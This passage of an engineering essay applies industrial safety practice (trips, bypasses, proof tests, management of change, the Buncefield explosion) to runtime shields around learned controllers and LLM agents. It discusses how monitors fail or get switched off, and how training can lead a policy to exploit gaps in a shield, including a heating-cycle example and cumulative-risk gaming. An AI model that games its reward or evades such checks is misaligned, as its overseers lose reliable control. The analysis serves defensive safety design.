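This is a strong result. When Vyas and Mercangöz used small models in a similar role on a different simulated plant, at least a quarter of the faults still stopped that plant. In Alhazmi's runs without the checking program, Sonnet-5 at high effort still kept the plant within its limits all 39 times, so the program was not responsible for the success.

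However, a fixed table of rules that switched on the same protective components when alarms persisted prevented trips just as well. On the five scenarios that tripped the basic loops, the rules identified the cause in 2 of 15 runs, while Sonnet-5 at high effort identified it in all 15. A correct diagnosis helps staff repair the plant, but a company that only wants fewer demands on its trip system could use the rules, which are much easier to check.

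The three trips had different causes. Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed a feed imbalance as a sticking valve. GLM-5.2 once abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, and once intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself. In both GLM-5.2 trips, each action looked acceptable on its own, so a check on one action at a time did not catch the problem. Across all the models, needless intervention occurred in 42 of the 60 runs where the right response was to do nothing, but only one of those runs ended in a trip.

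Alhazmi lists several limits. The study used one simulated process, made no comparison with human operators and claims no safety integrity level. Every scenario that tripped the basic loops could be solved with existing components. The model also had plenty of time. In one scenario the plant took about six hours to trip without help, and the simulation allowed three minutes for each decision to take effect. The same model would be far too slow for the reactor.

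The design of the tests makes it hard to say how the models would have performed at Milford Haven. Alhazmi added no artificial sensor or valve faults, so no test included a display that showed a shut valve as open. The tests also counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip. That is reasonable when the plant could be saved, but the results do not show whether a model would shut down a plant that could not be saved.

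### Whether the ceiling should apply to a model

A language model that works through the control system is part of it, so the factor-of-10 limit on risk reduction from control-system layers applies to the model too. For risk reduction above 10, the rules are stricter for the model than for a person. IEC 61511 lets a plant include an operator in a safety function if it accounts for the operator's failures. TR 5469, the guidance on AI in safety functions, has no similar provision for a network that nobody knows how to verify adequately.

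The model arguably deserves more generous treatment than an operator, because it doesn't get bored, can read every alarm in a flood, and is cheap to test. At the prices in the table, 29 runs would cost about $2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and $67 with Sonnet-5 at high effort. To support a factor of 100, a company would need 299 runs without a failure. No company could put an operator through that many real emergencies, but testing a model that many times would cost between $21 and $694.

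But the runs have to represent the emergencies that the plant will face. Alhazmi's 15 runs on the scenarios that tripped the basic loops covered only five scenarios, each with three versions of the noise. Even if they had been 15 unrelated emergencies, 15 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, which is too high for a factor of 10. A company that replaced the model with a newer version would have to start again. And if 100 plants used the same model, one blind spot could affect them all, whereas 100 operators would probably not all make the same mistake.

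A maximum credit of 10 therefore seems right for a language model too, with no credit until the plant has tested the model on a wide range of the plant's faults, including false readings. This credit should replace the operator's rather than multiply it. If a person approves the model's proposals after reading the model's own summary, the two together still count as one layer.

The plant would also have to subtract the demands that the model creates. Suppose a plant like the reactor has 20 harmless disturbances a year, and the model turns one in 60 of them into a demand on the trip, the rate across Alhazmi's runs. That adds 0.33 demands a year. Even if the model prevented nine-tenths of the original 0.2 demands a year, the total would rise to 0.35, and the trip would have to be more reliable than before. One trip in 60 runs is too few to estimate that rate well, so the plant would need many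 more tests on days when nothing is wrong.

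## Keeping the safety layer in force: bypasses, tests, changes and access

The reactor's trip can meet its target when it enters service and miss it badly a year later, even if its design is sound. A technician may switch it off for a repair and forget to switch it back on, or a retrained policy may require the trip to act more often. IEC 61511 therefore has separate clauses on operation, maintenance and modification, and a shield needs the same care.

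### Bypasses

A bypass deliberately disables a safety function, normally for a limited time. Plants sometimes need one, for example to replace a transmitter without stopping production. While the reactor runs with its trip on bypass, only the relief valve protects the vessel, and the rate at which the vessel would burst rises from once in 100,000 years to once in 500. A PFD of 0.005 is equivalent to the trip being unavailable for 44 hours a year, so a single day on bypass would use up more than half of that allowance, and 44 hours would use up all of it even if the trip never failed.

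The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, requires a key lock or password on every bypass switch, and an alarm or procedure to tell the operator when any part of the safety system is bypassed. Alarms and manual shutdown should keep working during a bypass. The 2016 edition also requires substitute protection whenever a safety function is out of service while the hazard is present, according to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018). Operators must also know the maximum time allowed for a bypass, according to a passage of the standard reproduced by Instrumentation Tools.

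US law is more specific about offshore platforms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General platform operations* permits a bypass only for start-up, maintenance or testing, and only on the minimum number of devices. A visual indicator must mark each bypassed device, and someone must watch the conditions the device would have monitored and be able to shut the equipment down.

An operator could not substitute for the reactor's trip, because a fast pressure rise would leave only about six seconds to react. The company could do the repair between batches, with the steam shut off by hand, or install a second transmitter so that the trip keeps working during the repair. In *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, the US Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) recommends this kind of redundancy and suggests a timer that automatically puts an interlock back into service after start-up.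 Chevron forbids its staff to bypass critical protection to keep production going during abnormal conditions, when the temptation is greatest.

One line in a configuration file may be enough to bypass a shield. A shield may also have a monitoring mode, in which it records unsafe commands but lets them through. This is useful in trials but dangerous if somebody leaves it on. The mode needs a named person to authorise it, a notice on the operator's screen, and an expiry time after which the shield automatically starts blocking again. While the shield isn't blocking, a fixed cap on the steam valve could stand in for it. Uber had no such substitute for the factory braking it disabled before the Tempe crash.

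### How often people defeat machine guards

Many bypasses have no permit. Most of the evidence comes from German machine shops. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected estimates from about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to the German accident insurers' association, DGUV, the experts' answers implied that people had permanently or temporarily tampered with at least 37% of stationary industrial machines.

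The association repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 with 839 people, mostly safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports their estimate that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% for particular tasks and 10% permanently. Of the respondents, 57% thought the practice had declined. The new estimate is lower than the earlier one, but this may not reflect an improvement, because the earlier study concentrated on metalworking and the new estimate for wood and metal firms is still 39.6%. Both surveys rely on opinion rather than inspection, and the association recruited many of the later participants at trade fairs and through social media.

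The respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), set-up (52%) and repair (51%) as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards. These tasks usually require somebody to see the machine move. Workers defeat movable guards, such as hinged doors, most often. Of the respondents, 45% said that workers defeat these guards frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. A photograph in DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) shows one method, in which somebody has put a spare actuator (the part normally attached to the door) into the door switch so that the machine registers the door as closed even when it is open.

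Half of the respondents could recall a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been tampered with. Where managers tolerated tampering, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. One respondent in five had seen the machine manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard.

### Removing the motive

ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, treats defeat as a design problem. The third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and an annex on those motives. In practice, designers list the jobs people do on the machine, identify the ones the guard obstructs, and provide a safe way to do them. The slow manual mode on industrial robots, for example, lets a person stand beside the arm to teach it without disabling anything.

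Designers then make safeguards harder to defeat and make any defeat easier to notice. IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards* suggests that the control system compare the guard's position with the stage of the process. On the press described earlier, the operator opens the guard hundreds of times in a shift, so if the switch signals a closed guard all day, somebody has probably defeated the switch. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, according to the same article, a manufacturer who learns that users regularly bypass a safeguard has to find out why and make changes if necessary.

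Engineers who tune the reactor's policy will have similar reasons to switch off its shield, because it hides what the policy would have done. The shield could record the policy's command beside the one it sent to the valve, and the engineers could experiment in a simulator with the shield off. A shield that blocks many harmless commands also gives the production team a reason to loosen it. Reducing needless interventions, as Thumm and colleagues did for the robot arm, therefore makes the shield more likely to stay on.

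### Proof tests and what they miss

The PFD formula, λT/2, makes the cost of a postponed test easy to calculate. The reactor's trip needs a test every 100 days. Suppose the company tests it only at the annual shutdown, and later starts shutting down every three years to save money:

| Test interval | PFD | Average time between bursts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days | 0.005 | 100,000 years |
| 1 year | 0.018 | 28,000 years |
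| 3 years | 0.054 | 9,300 years |

Lengthening the test interval from one year to three triples the PFD, even though the equipment is unchanged. A fault is also more likely to be discovered during a real demand than it was with yearly tests. At 0.2 demands a year, the chance of at least one demand between tests rises from 18% to 45%.

These figures assume that each test finds every hidden fault. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists reasons why tests fall short. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, for instance, would use it up. Other tests would stop production or expose workers to pressure or toxic material, and some methods miss faults in duplicate channels.

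HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* calculates the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a valve with invented failure rates. With a full test only at the plant's shutdown every four years, the PFD is 0.032. Also moving the valve part of the way every three months, which doesn't interrupt production, reveals a stuck valve or a blocked solenoid and cuts the PFD to 0.015. But this partial test can't show whether the valve closes fully. Even with a partial test every hour, the faults it misses would keep the PFD at 0.014.

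The same thing could happen at the sensor end of the reactor's trip. Suppose the technician tests the trip every 100 days by feeding an electrical signal into the logic solver and watching the valve close, which leaves the transmitter untested. If technicians check the transmitter only every four years, its faults alone contribute 0.0175 to the trip's PFD of 0.021, which is more than four times the target. The 2003 text requires plants to test the whole chain, from sensor to final element, with a written procedure.

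A shield's software doesn't wear out, but it can stop working unnoticed. The program may have failed to restart after a power cut, or somebody may have loaded an old model. A proof test can find such faults if it covers the whole path from the sensor to the valve. A test that feeds made-up readings to the shield's code and checks only its outputs doesn't cover the whole path, and neither does the technician's electrical signal.

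### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, reports that the tank's level gauge stuck at 3.05 in the morning. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. An independent high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it did not work. Petrol began to overflow at 5.37, and the vapour exploded shortly after six. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

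The switch had a test lever with three positions. In the horizontal position, the switch worked normally. When a technician raised the lever, the alarm circuit responded as if the tank were full. The lowered position was for using the same product to detect low levels, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers didn't fit it, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. Without it, a technician could leave the lever down after a test, or the lever could fall.

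A technician could therefore test the switch, get the right result and leave it disabled. The PFD formula assumes that a test leaves the equipment working, but here more frequent tests would have created more chances to disable the switch. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year, and each time the switch became the only automatic protection against an overfill. Staff did not enter these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. The depot had also kept Tank 912 in use for about three months in 2004 although people knew its previous switch was broken, and another busy petrol tank had run without a working switch for at least nine months. In effect, these were bypasses with no time limit. The COMAH Competent Authority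 blames management for failing to consider the unreliable gauge and the inoperable switch together.

The investigation also found that the depot had no proper procedure for assessing changes when it replaced the switches in 2004. An assessment should have included checking whether the new design needed a different test procedure, and it might well have revealed what the padlock was for.

### Changes that reopen the analysis

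Process plants call this review "management of change". Before anyone modifies a safety instrumented system, the 2003 text requires an analysis of the effect on safety and a formal authorisation. If the change affects safety, the engineers repeat the work from the earliest design stage it affects. A change to the trip's logic normally requires a full proof test.

A note in the 2003 text also advises plants to review any change to the control system, the process or the operating conditions that might alter the nature or frequency of demands on the safety system. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition requires procedures to identify changes that affect what the safety system has to do, such as a redesigned control system or different staffing.

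Retraining the reactor's policy is a change of this kind, even if the new version runs on the same computer under the same name. In the earlier examples, retraining could raise the demand rate from 0.2 a year to 0.5 or even 20. Plants can skip the full review for a replacement in kind, which is an exact duplicate or an approved substitute that leaves the safety system as it is. A retrained policy isn't a duplicate, and nobody can sensibly approve it as a substitute before comparing the demands that the two versions create. The team could run both through the same simulated upsets, including concentrated feed, and count how often each needs correction.

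New equipment can change the hazard. Suppose the company fits a larger steam control valve, which raises the fastest pressure rise from 0.15 to 0.2 bar a second. The pressure could then climb by 1.5 bar during the trip's 7.5-second response. With the trip still set at 8.6 bar and a measurement error of 0.2 bar, it could reach 10.3 bar, above the vessel's limit of 10. The trip point has to come down to 8.3 bar. Similarly, a shield that brings a robot arm to rest before contact may be good enough while the arm holds a soft gripper. If the company gives the arm a knife, a person who walks into the stationary arm can be badly cut.

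A software update can affect the policy and the shield at once if they share a computer. For example, a new sensor driver might average the pressure reading over the last four seconds. During a fast rise, both would then get a reading that lags by about two seconds and is 0.3 bar too low. The update would not affect the reactor's separate trip. If the policy and the shield share software, the company can at least test the update on both together before it goes live. If they run on separate computers, it can update one a few weeks before the other.

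People under pressure to keep production running tend to relax trip thresholds. After several unwanted trips, raising the setting from 8.6 to 8.8 bar would seem minor. In a slow upset, with pressure rising at 0.05 bar a second, the peak would still be below 9.4 bar, so experience would make the change seem harmless. In a fast upset, however, the pressure could reach 10.1 bar. A shield's thresholds are even easier to change, because a developer can edit them without visiting the plant. Changes to them should go through the same review as changes to the trip setting, and the manager responsible for output should not approve them.

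### Who can write to the safety layer

Reviewing changes only works if people cannot change the safety layer without a review. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could alter the gauge's alarm settings, although there is no sign that this contributed to the accident. The 2003 text requires that the operator interface be unable to change the safety system's software. Engineers make changes through a separate interface with its own access control. The plant may have to disconnect this interface during normal operation. Sensors that accept remote settings need write protection unless a safety review allows otherwise.

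The same text covers bypasses that operators select in the control system, which passes them to the safety system. If a control system failure could stop the safety system from acting through such a bypass, the control system becomes safety-related. A learned policy that could set a bypass would therefore become part of the safety layer and have to meet all of its requirements.

Safety layers need protection from attackers as well as careless staff. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through its connected networks and tried to install their own code. The controllers shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the attack. Separate safety hardware gives little protection against an intruder who can reprogram it over a shared network. A simple defence is a physical key switch at the cabinet that blocks new programs unless it is in the programming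 position, provided staff don't leave it there.

According to Primatech, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system that covers human error as well as deliberate attacks. For a shield, the assessment should include the computers that train and deploy the policy. If the account that uploads a new policy every few weeks can also overwrite the shield, a faulty script or an attacker with the account's password could replace both.

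### A routine for the reactor's shield

The company can turn these requirements into a short routine. It begins with a list of changes that reopen the analysis:

| Change | What the team checks again |
| --- | --- |
| Retrained policy or new reward | Demand rate, and the required reliability of the shield and trip |
| New valve, tool or permitted command | Hazards, fastest pressure rise, trip point and shield model |
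| New feed, product or operating range | Whether the shield's model still covers the process |
| Update to shared software | Policy and shield together, with a full test |
| New shield threshold or model | The shield's whole design, with a full test |
| Fewer operators or longer shifts | Any credit for responses to alarms |

Each time the shield intervenes, it should record the command it received, the command it sent, the rule that applied and the margin to the limit. It should also record the sensor readings and the versions of the policy and the shield, so that engineers can reproduce the event. The 2003 text requires plants to analyse the causes of demands and false trips, so somebody has to read the log and add the cause of each intervention.

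The team tests the shield by injecting unsafe commands in the policy's place. A failed shield would let these commands reach the steam valve, so the team should run the test between batches, with the steam shut off upstream. A technician uses a hand pump to apply real pressure to the transmitter while a test program commands the valve to open fully. The technician then checks the valve's actual position as well as the number on the screen. Further tests use commands slightly inside and outside the limit, a command that is not a valid number, and no command at all. Stopping the shield's computer should make the watchdog close the valve.

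After returning the system to normal operation, the technician injects one more unsafe command. If the shield lets it through, the test may have left the shield disabled, as happened with the switch at Buncefield.

Intervention counts give earlier warning than trip counts. If the shield normally intervenes about 43 times a day, a doubling is obvious within a day or two, whereas trip demands could double without anyone noticing for years. Interventions come in bursts, so counting separate episodes is better than counting individual commands. A rising count may mean that a retrained policy is running closer to the limit, but a drifting transmitter or a change in the feed could have the same effect. Until the team knows the cause, it should go back to the previous policy or lower the pressure target. Loosening the threshold would also reduce the count, but it would hide the problem.

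A sudden fall in the count also needs an explanation. The policy may have improved, or it may have found a gap in the shield's model. If the count covers only blocked commands, somebody may also have left the shield in monitoring mode. Injecting a test command would reveal a disabled shield within minutes, but finding a gap in the model requires the simulator test described earlier, with the shield switched off.

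## Testing the argument from interlocks to shields

A trip lets a plant run a controller that nobody has proved safe, so a shield should let a company do the same with a learned policy. Written out in full, this argument from industrial precedent has six premises:

1. Testing cannot show that a complex, frequently changed controller is reliable enough.
2. Engineers can show that a simple safety layer is reliable.
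3. They can state the hazard in a few measured variables.
4. The layer can bring the system to a safe state in time.
5. The controller and the layer fail independently enough.
6. The demands on the layer do not seek out its gaps.

The first premise explains why the controller needs a safety layer, but the case for trusting that layer depends on the other five. A company that accepts the first premise but can't establish the rest hasn't shown that either the controller or the layer can be trusted.

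### How many hours a test would need

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out how much a perfect test record proves. They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and they describe the assessor's initial opinion of that rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program survives another t hours is:

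[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

Here b acts like hours of good experience that the assessor credits before the test begins. An assessor with no prior opinion sets a to 1 and b to 0, which leaves:

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000.

Suppose the company wants to remove the reactor's trip and rely on the policy and the relief valve. The policy must then overheat the vessel no more than 0.001 times a year, which is a 2% chance over a 20-year life. Setting t₀ / (t₀ + 20) equal to 0.98 gives t₀ = 980 years, or 8.6 million hours, of operation without overheating. Aircraft requirements are stricter, at one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put a billion failure-free hours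 at about 115,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less than one might hope. In the test data from one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can rule that out. Retraining changes a policy far more than a repair changes a program. If the company retrains every month and the assessor starts afresh each time, then even after a month without failure the assessor can give a version at most an even chance of running a second month without one.

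Airliners fly with software that no one has tested for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this can be reasonable. Evidence from development gives the assessor enough initial confidence to justify a modest period of service, and a clean record in that period justifies a longer one. In the formula, strong initial confidence corresponds to a large b. An assessor who credited the reactor's policy with 900 good years in advance would need only 80 more. For conventional software, this advance credit comes from knowing how the program works, but assessors know much less about how a learned policy works.

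With enough computers, simulation can supply 980 years of operation in a few hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has changed the situation since their first paper, but add that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of judging whether each result was right. If a team thinks there is a 5% chance that its simulator leaves out something dangerous, further simulated hours won't reduce that 5%.

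The 2011 paper also explains that the limit on what anyone can claim for software depends on the system and the available evidence. Some readers had taken the first paper to set a fixed limit. Testing might well justify enough trust in a learned controller whose worst mistake spoils a batch, but it can't for the reactor's policy, so the first premise holds there. However, the mathematics applies to any complex program, including a complex shield.

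### A pressure switch and a computed shield

The usual solution is to put the safety functions in a small separate system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this because it simplifies evaluation, and in 2011 they noted that a nuclear protection program could in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system. A pressure switch is even simpler. Its maker may have sold thousands, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from records, and a technician can test the whole function with a hand pump. The only design decision is the pressure setting, which an engineer can check with a line of arithmetic.

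The evidence for a computed shield is mostly a proof, and Littlewood and Strigini see two difficulties with proofs. A proof may contain a mistake, though better tools can make this less likely. It also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and no tool can guarantee that the description matches the real plant. Verification tools had improved by 2011, but according to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

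Past success with similar shields is weak evidence that a new one is adequate, unless the record is very long. For a method that has succeeded in all n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success as (n + 1) / (n + 2), again for an assessor with no prior opinion. If a company's ten earlier shield models were all adequate, the chance that the eleventh is adequate would be 11 in 12. To reach 99.9%, the company would need 998 earlier models, all adequate.

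Designers can also learn the model from data. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) describe such a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. It predicts the system's next states, with a margin of uncertainty, and lets the policy act only while a simple backup controller could very probably bring the system back to a safe region. The safety proof holds for any policy, however badly trained. But the designers must already have the backup controller, a region the system never leaves under that controller, and known limits on outside disturbances. On the reactor, concentrated feed could exceed those limits.

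Their guarantee also weakens with every step, because the bound on the chance of a violation over a whole run is the sum of the tolerances for each step. The reactor's policy sends 6.3 million commands a year. To keep the total below 0.001 a year, the tolerance for each command would have to be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a tolerance of one in 10,000, the bound would reach 100% after 14 hours. The real risk could be far lower than the bound, but the company would have no proof of that. It would also be hard to gather enough data to confirm a model's predictions at a tolerance of one in six billion.

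A defender of shields can reply that the model only has to be pessimistic, which is much easier than being accurate. This is a good reply for the reactor, where the model needs only a few worst-case figures that an engineer can check by hand, so the shield is nearly as easy to justify as the trip. The reply works less well when the model has to cover how people walk or what a program will do, because a shield based on pessimistic assumptions would then forbid almost everything.

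### Stating the hazard and reaching safety

The reactor bursts when its pressure gets too high, and a transmitter can measure that pressure. Few hazards are as easy to measure. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety for AI systems that act physically, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction with no harmful wording can still produce a dangerous movement. A filter that checks only the instruction doesn't account for the robot's surroundings or what its joints can do.

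When designers can't measure a hazard, they can limit a related quantity that they can measure. A robot's laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, which is a reasonable proxy for danger to people. A bank can cap the money a program may transfer in a day. Each limit protects only against harm that depends on the measured quantity, so designers need to list the other harms, which require other protection.

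Whether a safe state exists also depends partly on design. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that designers can't compute a shield if no safe action exists, and suggests lowering the safety requirement where possible. A process engineer would probably rather change the plant. Software designers have the same choice. Suppose a program deletes 1,000 files a second and a monitor takes five seconds to stop it. The company permanently loses 5,000 files. If the storage system instead waits 24 hours before carrying out each deletion, the monitor has plenty of time to intervene before any files are lost.

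Stopping a system partway through a task can itself cause harm. A walking robot falls if its power is cut mid-step, and a program stopped after debiting one account but before crediting another leaves the money missing. Databases avoid the second problem with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all. The fourth premise therefore fails less often than it first appears to, provided someone builds in a way to undo unfinished work before the system goes into service.

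### How independent the layer has to be

No two systems in one plant are completely independent, so we need a number for how much independence is enough. In the earlier reactor calculation, at most one control failure in 100 could be allowed to disable the trip, even if the trip never failed for any other reason. A shield that reads the same transmitter as the policy and acts through the same valve falls far short of that standard.

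Bloomfield and Rushby separate systems by whether anyone can justify confidence in their guards. A geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, needs a position and a map, so engineers can assure it with conventional methods, whatever the AI does. A self-driving car also needs a guard against hitting people, but that guard has to recognise people, which generally requires more AI. Guardrails on a language model have a similar weakness, because they are not independent of the kind of system they check.

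Where the layer sits also matters. Feng and colleagues trace three ways an attack can spread through a robot. An attacker's laser can put a false object into the robot's distance readings. An intruder on its internal network can send speed commands directly to the motors. Tampered training data can plant a behaviour that appears only when the robot sees a particular scene.

A shield that reviews the policy's choices would probably stop dangerous commands from the tampered policy, if the shield's designers used different data from the policy's. It would miss the intruder's commands, which never pass through it, but a speed limiter in the motor drives would catch them. If the attacker used the laser to hide a real obstacle, the shield would fail along with the policy unless the shield had a different kind of sensor.

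### Demands that look for gaps

A valve sticks for reasons unrelated to the trip's setting, so whether the trip can handle the resulting overheating is a matter of chance. Training a policy, by contrast, reinforces whatever behavior raises the reward. The shield blocks actions the specification forbids, but the reward determines what the policy does where the specification has no rule.

Suppose the reactor's policy gets more reward from short bursts of full steam than from steady heating. The pressure stays below 8.6 bar, so neither the shield nor the trip acts, but each burst heats and cools the vessel wall. The designers allowed for 10,000 such cycles, which is nearly 14 years of production at two batches a day. At one burst every two minutes, the policy uses them up in two weeks. A weld could then crack at normal pressure, which the relief valve can't prevent, and the shield would have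 logged nothing.

In this example, no rule covered heating cycles, but a policy can also break a rule that the shield is meant to enforce. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that takes four steps and has to keep its total chance of an accident to 10%. At each step, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk. The shield, a probabilistic one of the kind described earlier, counts only the risk still to come, so it permits the risky action at every step. An agent that takes the risk every time has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of an accident. If the risky action earns more reward, training will tend to produce an agent that always chooses it.

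The shield could instead track the risks already taken. According to the article, that is hard to compute and tends to make the shield too cautious. A plant could use a cruder version that operators would at least understand, such as a daily limit on fast heating.

After training ends, a fixed policy no longer searches for gaps in the shield, but it keeps the behavior that exploits any it found. Defenders of the argument can fairly add that training in a simulator reveals many gaps before the policy reaches the plant. This works only if someone measures the harm separately from the shield. Fixing the gaps one by one also brings diminishing returns, as with software faults.

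Industry has this problem too, as when workers defeat machine guards to work faster. Feng and colleagues nevertheless assign "specification gaming", in which a system meets its literal goal but defeats the purpose, to the newest branch of robot safety, which deals with a machine's own decisions. They list mechanical failures, sensor faults and control malfunctions under the older branch, which is built around IEC 61508.

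Designers can narrow the gaps by limiting the harmful quantity directly, as the trip does, because to write a rule about valve positions they would have to anticipate every dangerous sequence of commands. The company can also change the reward, for example by penalizing each heating cycle, but only after an engineer has identified heating cycles as a problem.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

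All six premises treat an accident as a failure that the safety layer doesn't catch. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, thinks this leaves out a growing share of accidents. The trade magazine *Control* reports her argument to the process industry that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". These accidents come from the design and from interactions between parts, and software makes both harder to foresee. She wants industry to treat safety as a control problem instead of relying on redundancy. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a slide deck on this approach, attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, such as a wrong assumption about how the plant operates.

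The reactor's specification allows such an accident. It leaves the feed valve out of the trip because closing the feed isn't needed to stop the pressure from rising. Suppose the trip closes the steam valve and cold feed keeps flowing. The reaction slows, and unreacted material builds up. An operator resets the trip, as the procedure allows, and the policy commands full steam because the vessel is cold. With so much material ready to react, the pressure rises by 0.3 bar a second, twice the rate the designers assumed. The trip acts correctly at 8.6 bar, but the pressure climbs another 2.25 bar during the trip's 7.5-second response. The pressure therefore exceeds the vessel's limit of 10 bar even though every part has met its specification.

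Neither a better proof test nor a second transmitter would reveal this. Someone has to work out what happens to the feed after a trip. A shield needs the same analysis, because it may hold back the steam for hours while feed accumulates.

Defenders of interlocks reply that an interlock is one layer among several. In this example, the relief valve would still have a good chance of saving the vessel. Hazard analysis is meant to find wrong requirements, and a pressure limit also catches many interactions that nobody predicted. After the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson herself advised keeping hardware interlocks. The objection therefore applies only to treating these layers as sufficient.

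Several layers of protection can also decay together, and Leveson gives three examples in a 2026 article in *Process Safety and Environmental Protection*. At the Macondo oil well, faulty design and maintenance of the blowout preventer defeated its redundancy. The Bhopal chemical plant had many layers of defence, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them. The plant had also switched off some of its protection, including refrigeration. The Texas City refinery had an undersized drum for released material, along with alarms and level sensors that didn't work.

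Cost-cutting could do the same to the reactor. Testing the trip only every three years, as in the earlier example, raises its PFD to 0.054. If the relief valve also gets less attention and fails five times in 100 instead of once, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.054 × 0.05 = 0.00054 times a year, or once in about 1,850 years instead of once in 100,000. The hardware is still separate, but one budget decision has weakened both layers. The defenders' reply therefore depends on how well management looks after the layers.

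### Researchers who apply the precedent to AI

Feng and colleagues support applying industrial practice to AI, but as an addition to robots' existing safeguards. They describe three stages of robot safety, the first dealing with component faults, the next with the force of contact between robots and people, and the latest with a machine's own decisions. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, so a robot run by AI "still requires mechanical interlocks". They also recommend runtime checks that block unsafe commands and training that brings the model's behaviour closer to what people intend.

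In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI", in which developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", in which engineers treat the model as an untrusted part and build checks around it. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and want developers to stop pursuing it as the route to safety. Instead, they recommend external monitors, diverse components, partitions between parts, and ways to fail safely. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which they also wrote that year, applies lessons from critical systems to the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers.

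When AI does most of the work, they expect that the external check will probably need AI too, and they ask for checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". This creates a difficulty for their programme, because someone then has to demonstrate that a learned checker is reliable, which is the "safe AI" problem again, although perhaps in an easier form. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and a conventional program can check some AI-generated solutions. Where no such program exists, developers still have to work on making models behave well, which makes the combination that Feng and colleagues propose more convincing.

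The closest industrial precedent for a shield may be the limitation system in nuclear plants, described in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 report. These plants use three successive systems. The control system runs the reactor, the limitation system brings it back when it strays, and the shutdown system stops it. In the chemical reactor, the policy would be the control system, the shield would be the limitation system, and the trip would be the shutdown system. On this reading, the shield is useful because it makes shutdowns rarer, and the plant keeps its shutdown system.

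### A reactor, a mobile robot and a software agent

How well the six premises hold depends on the system. The table compares the heated reactor, a wheeled robot that delivers goods in a building full of people, and a language-model agent that manages a company's files, email and payments.

| Premise | Reactor | Mobile robot | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing can't establish the controller | Holds | Holds | Holds |
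| The layer is demonstrably reliable | Holds for the trip; shield needs work | Holds for a scanner; learned detection needs work | Holds for fixed limits; fails for a model that judges content |
| A few variables capture the hazard | Holds for overpressure | Needs work | Fails for most harms |
| A safe state is reachable in time | Holds | Holds at low speed | Needs work |
| Failures are independent enough | Holds for the trip; shield needs work | Needs work | Holds for limits outside the agent's control; fails for guardrails in the same model |
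| Demands don't seek out gaps | Needs work | Needs work | Fails |

Most of the remaining work for the reactor is on the shield, which needs the separation described earlier and a model simple enough to check. The heating cycles showed that the sixth premise needs attention even when the trip works perfectly, so an engineer should examine both how each new policy runs the plant and how often the trip acts.

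How well the argument applies to the robot depends largely on the robot's speed. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1.7 seconds and 1.4 metres to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers 3.4 metres. The robot therefore has to start braking when the person is 4.8 metres away, so it would hardly move in a busy corridor. At 0.5 metres per second, the distance falls to 1.6 metres.

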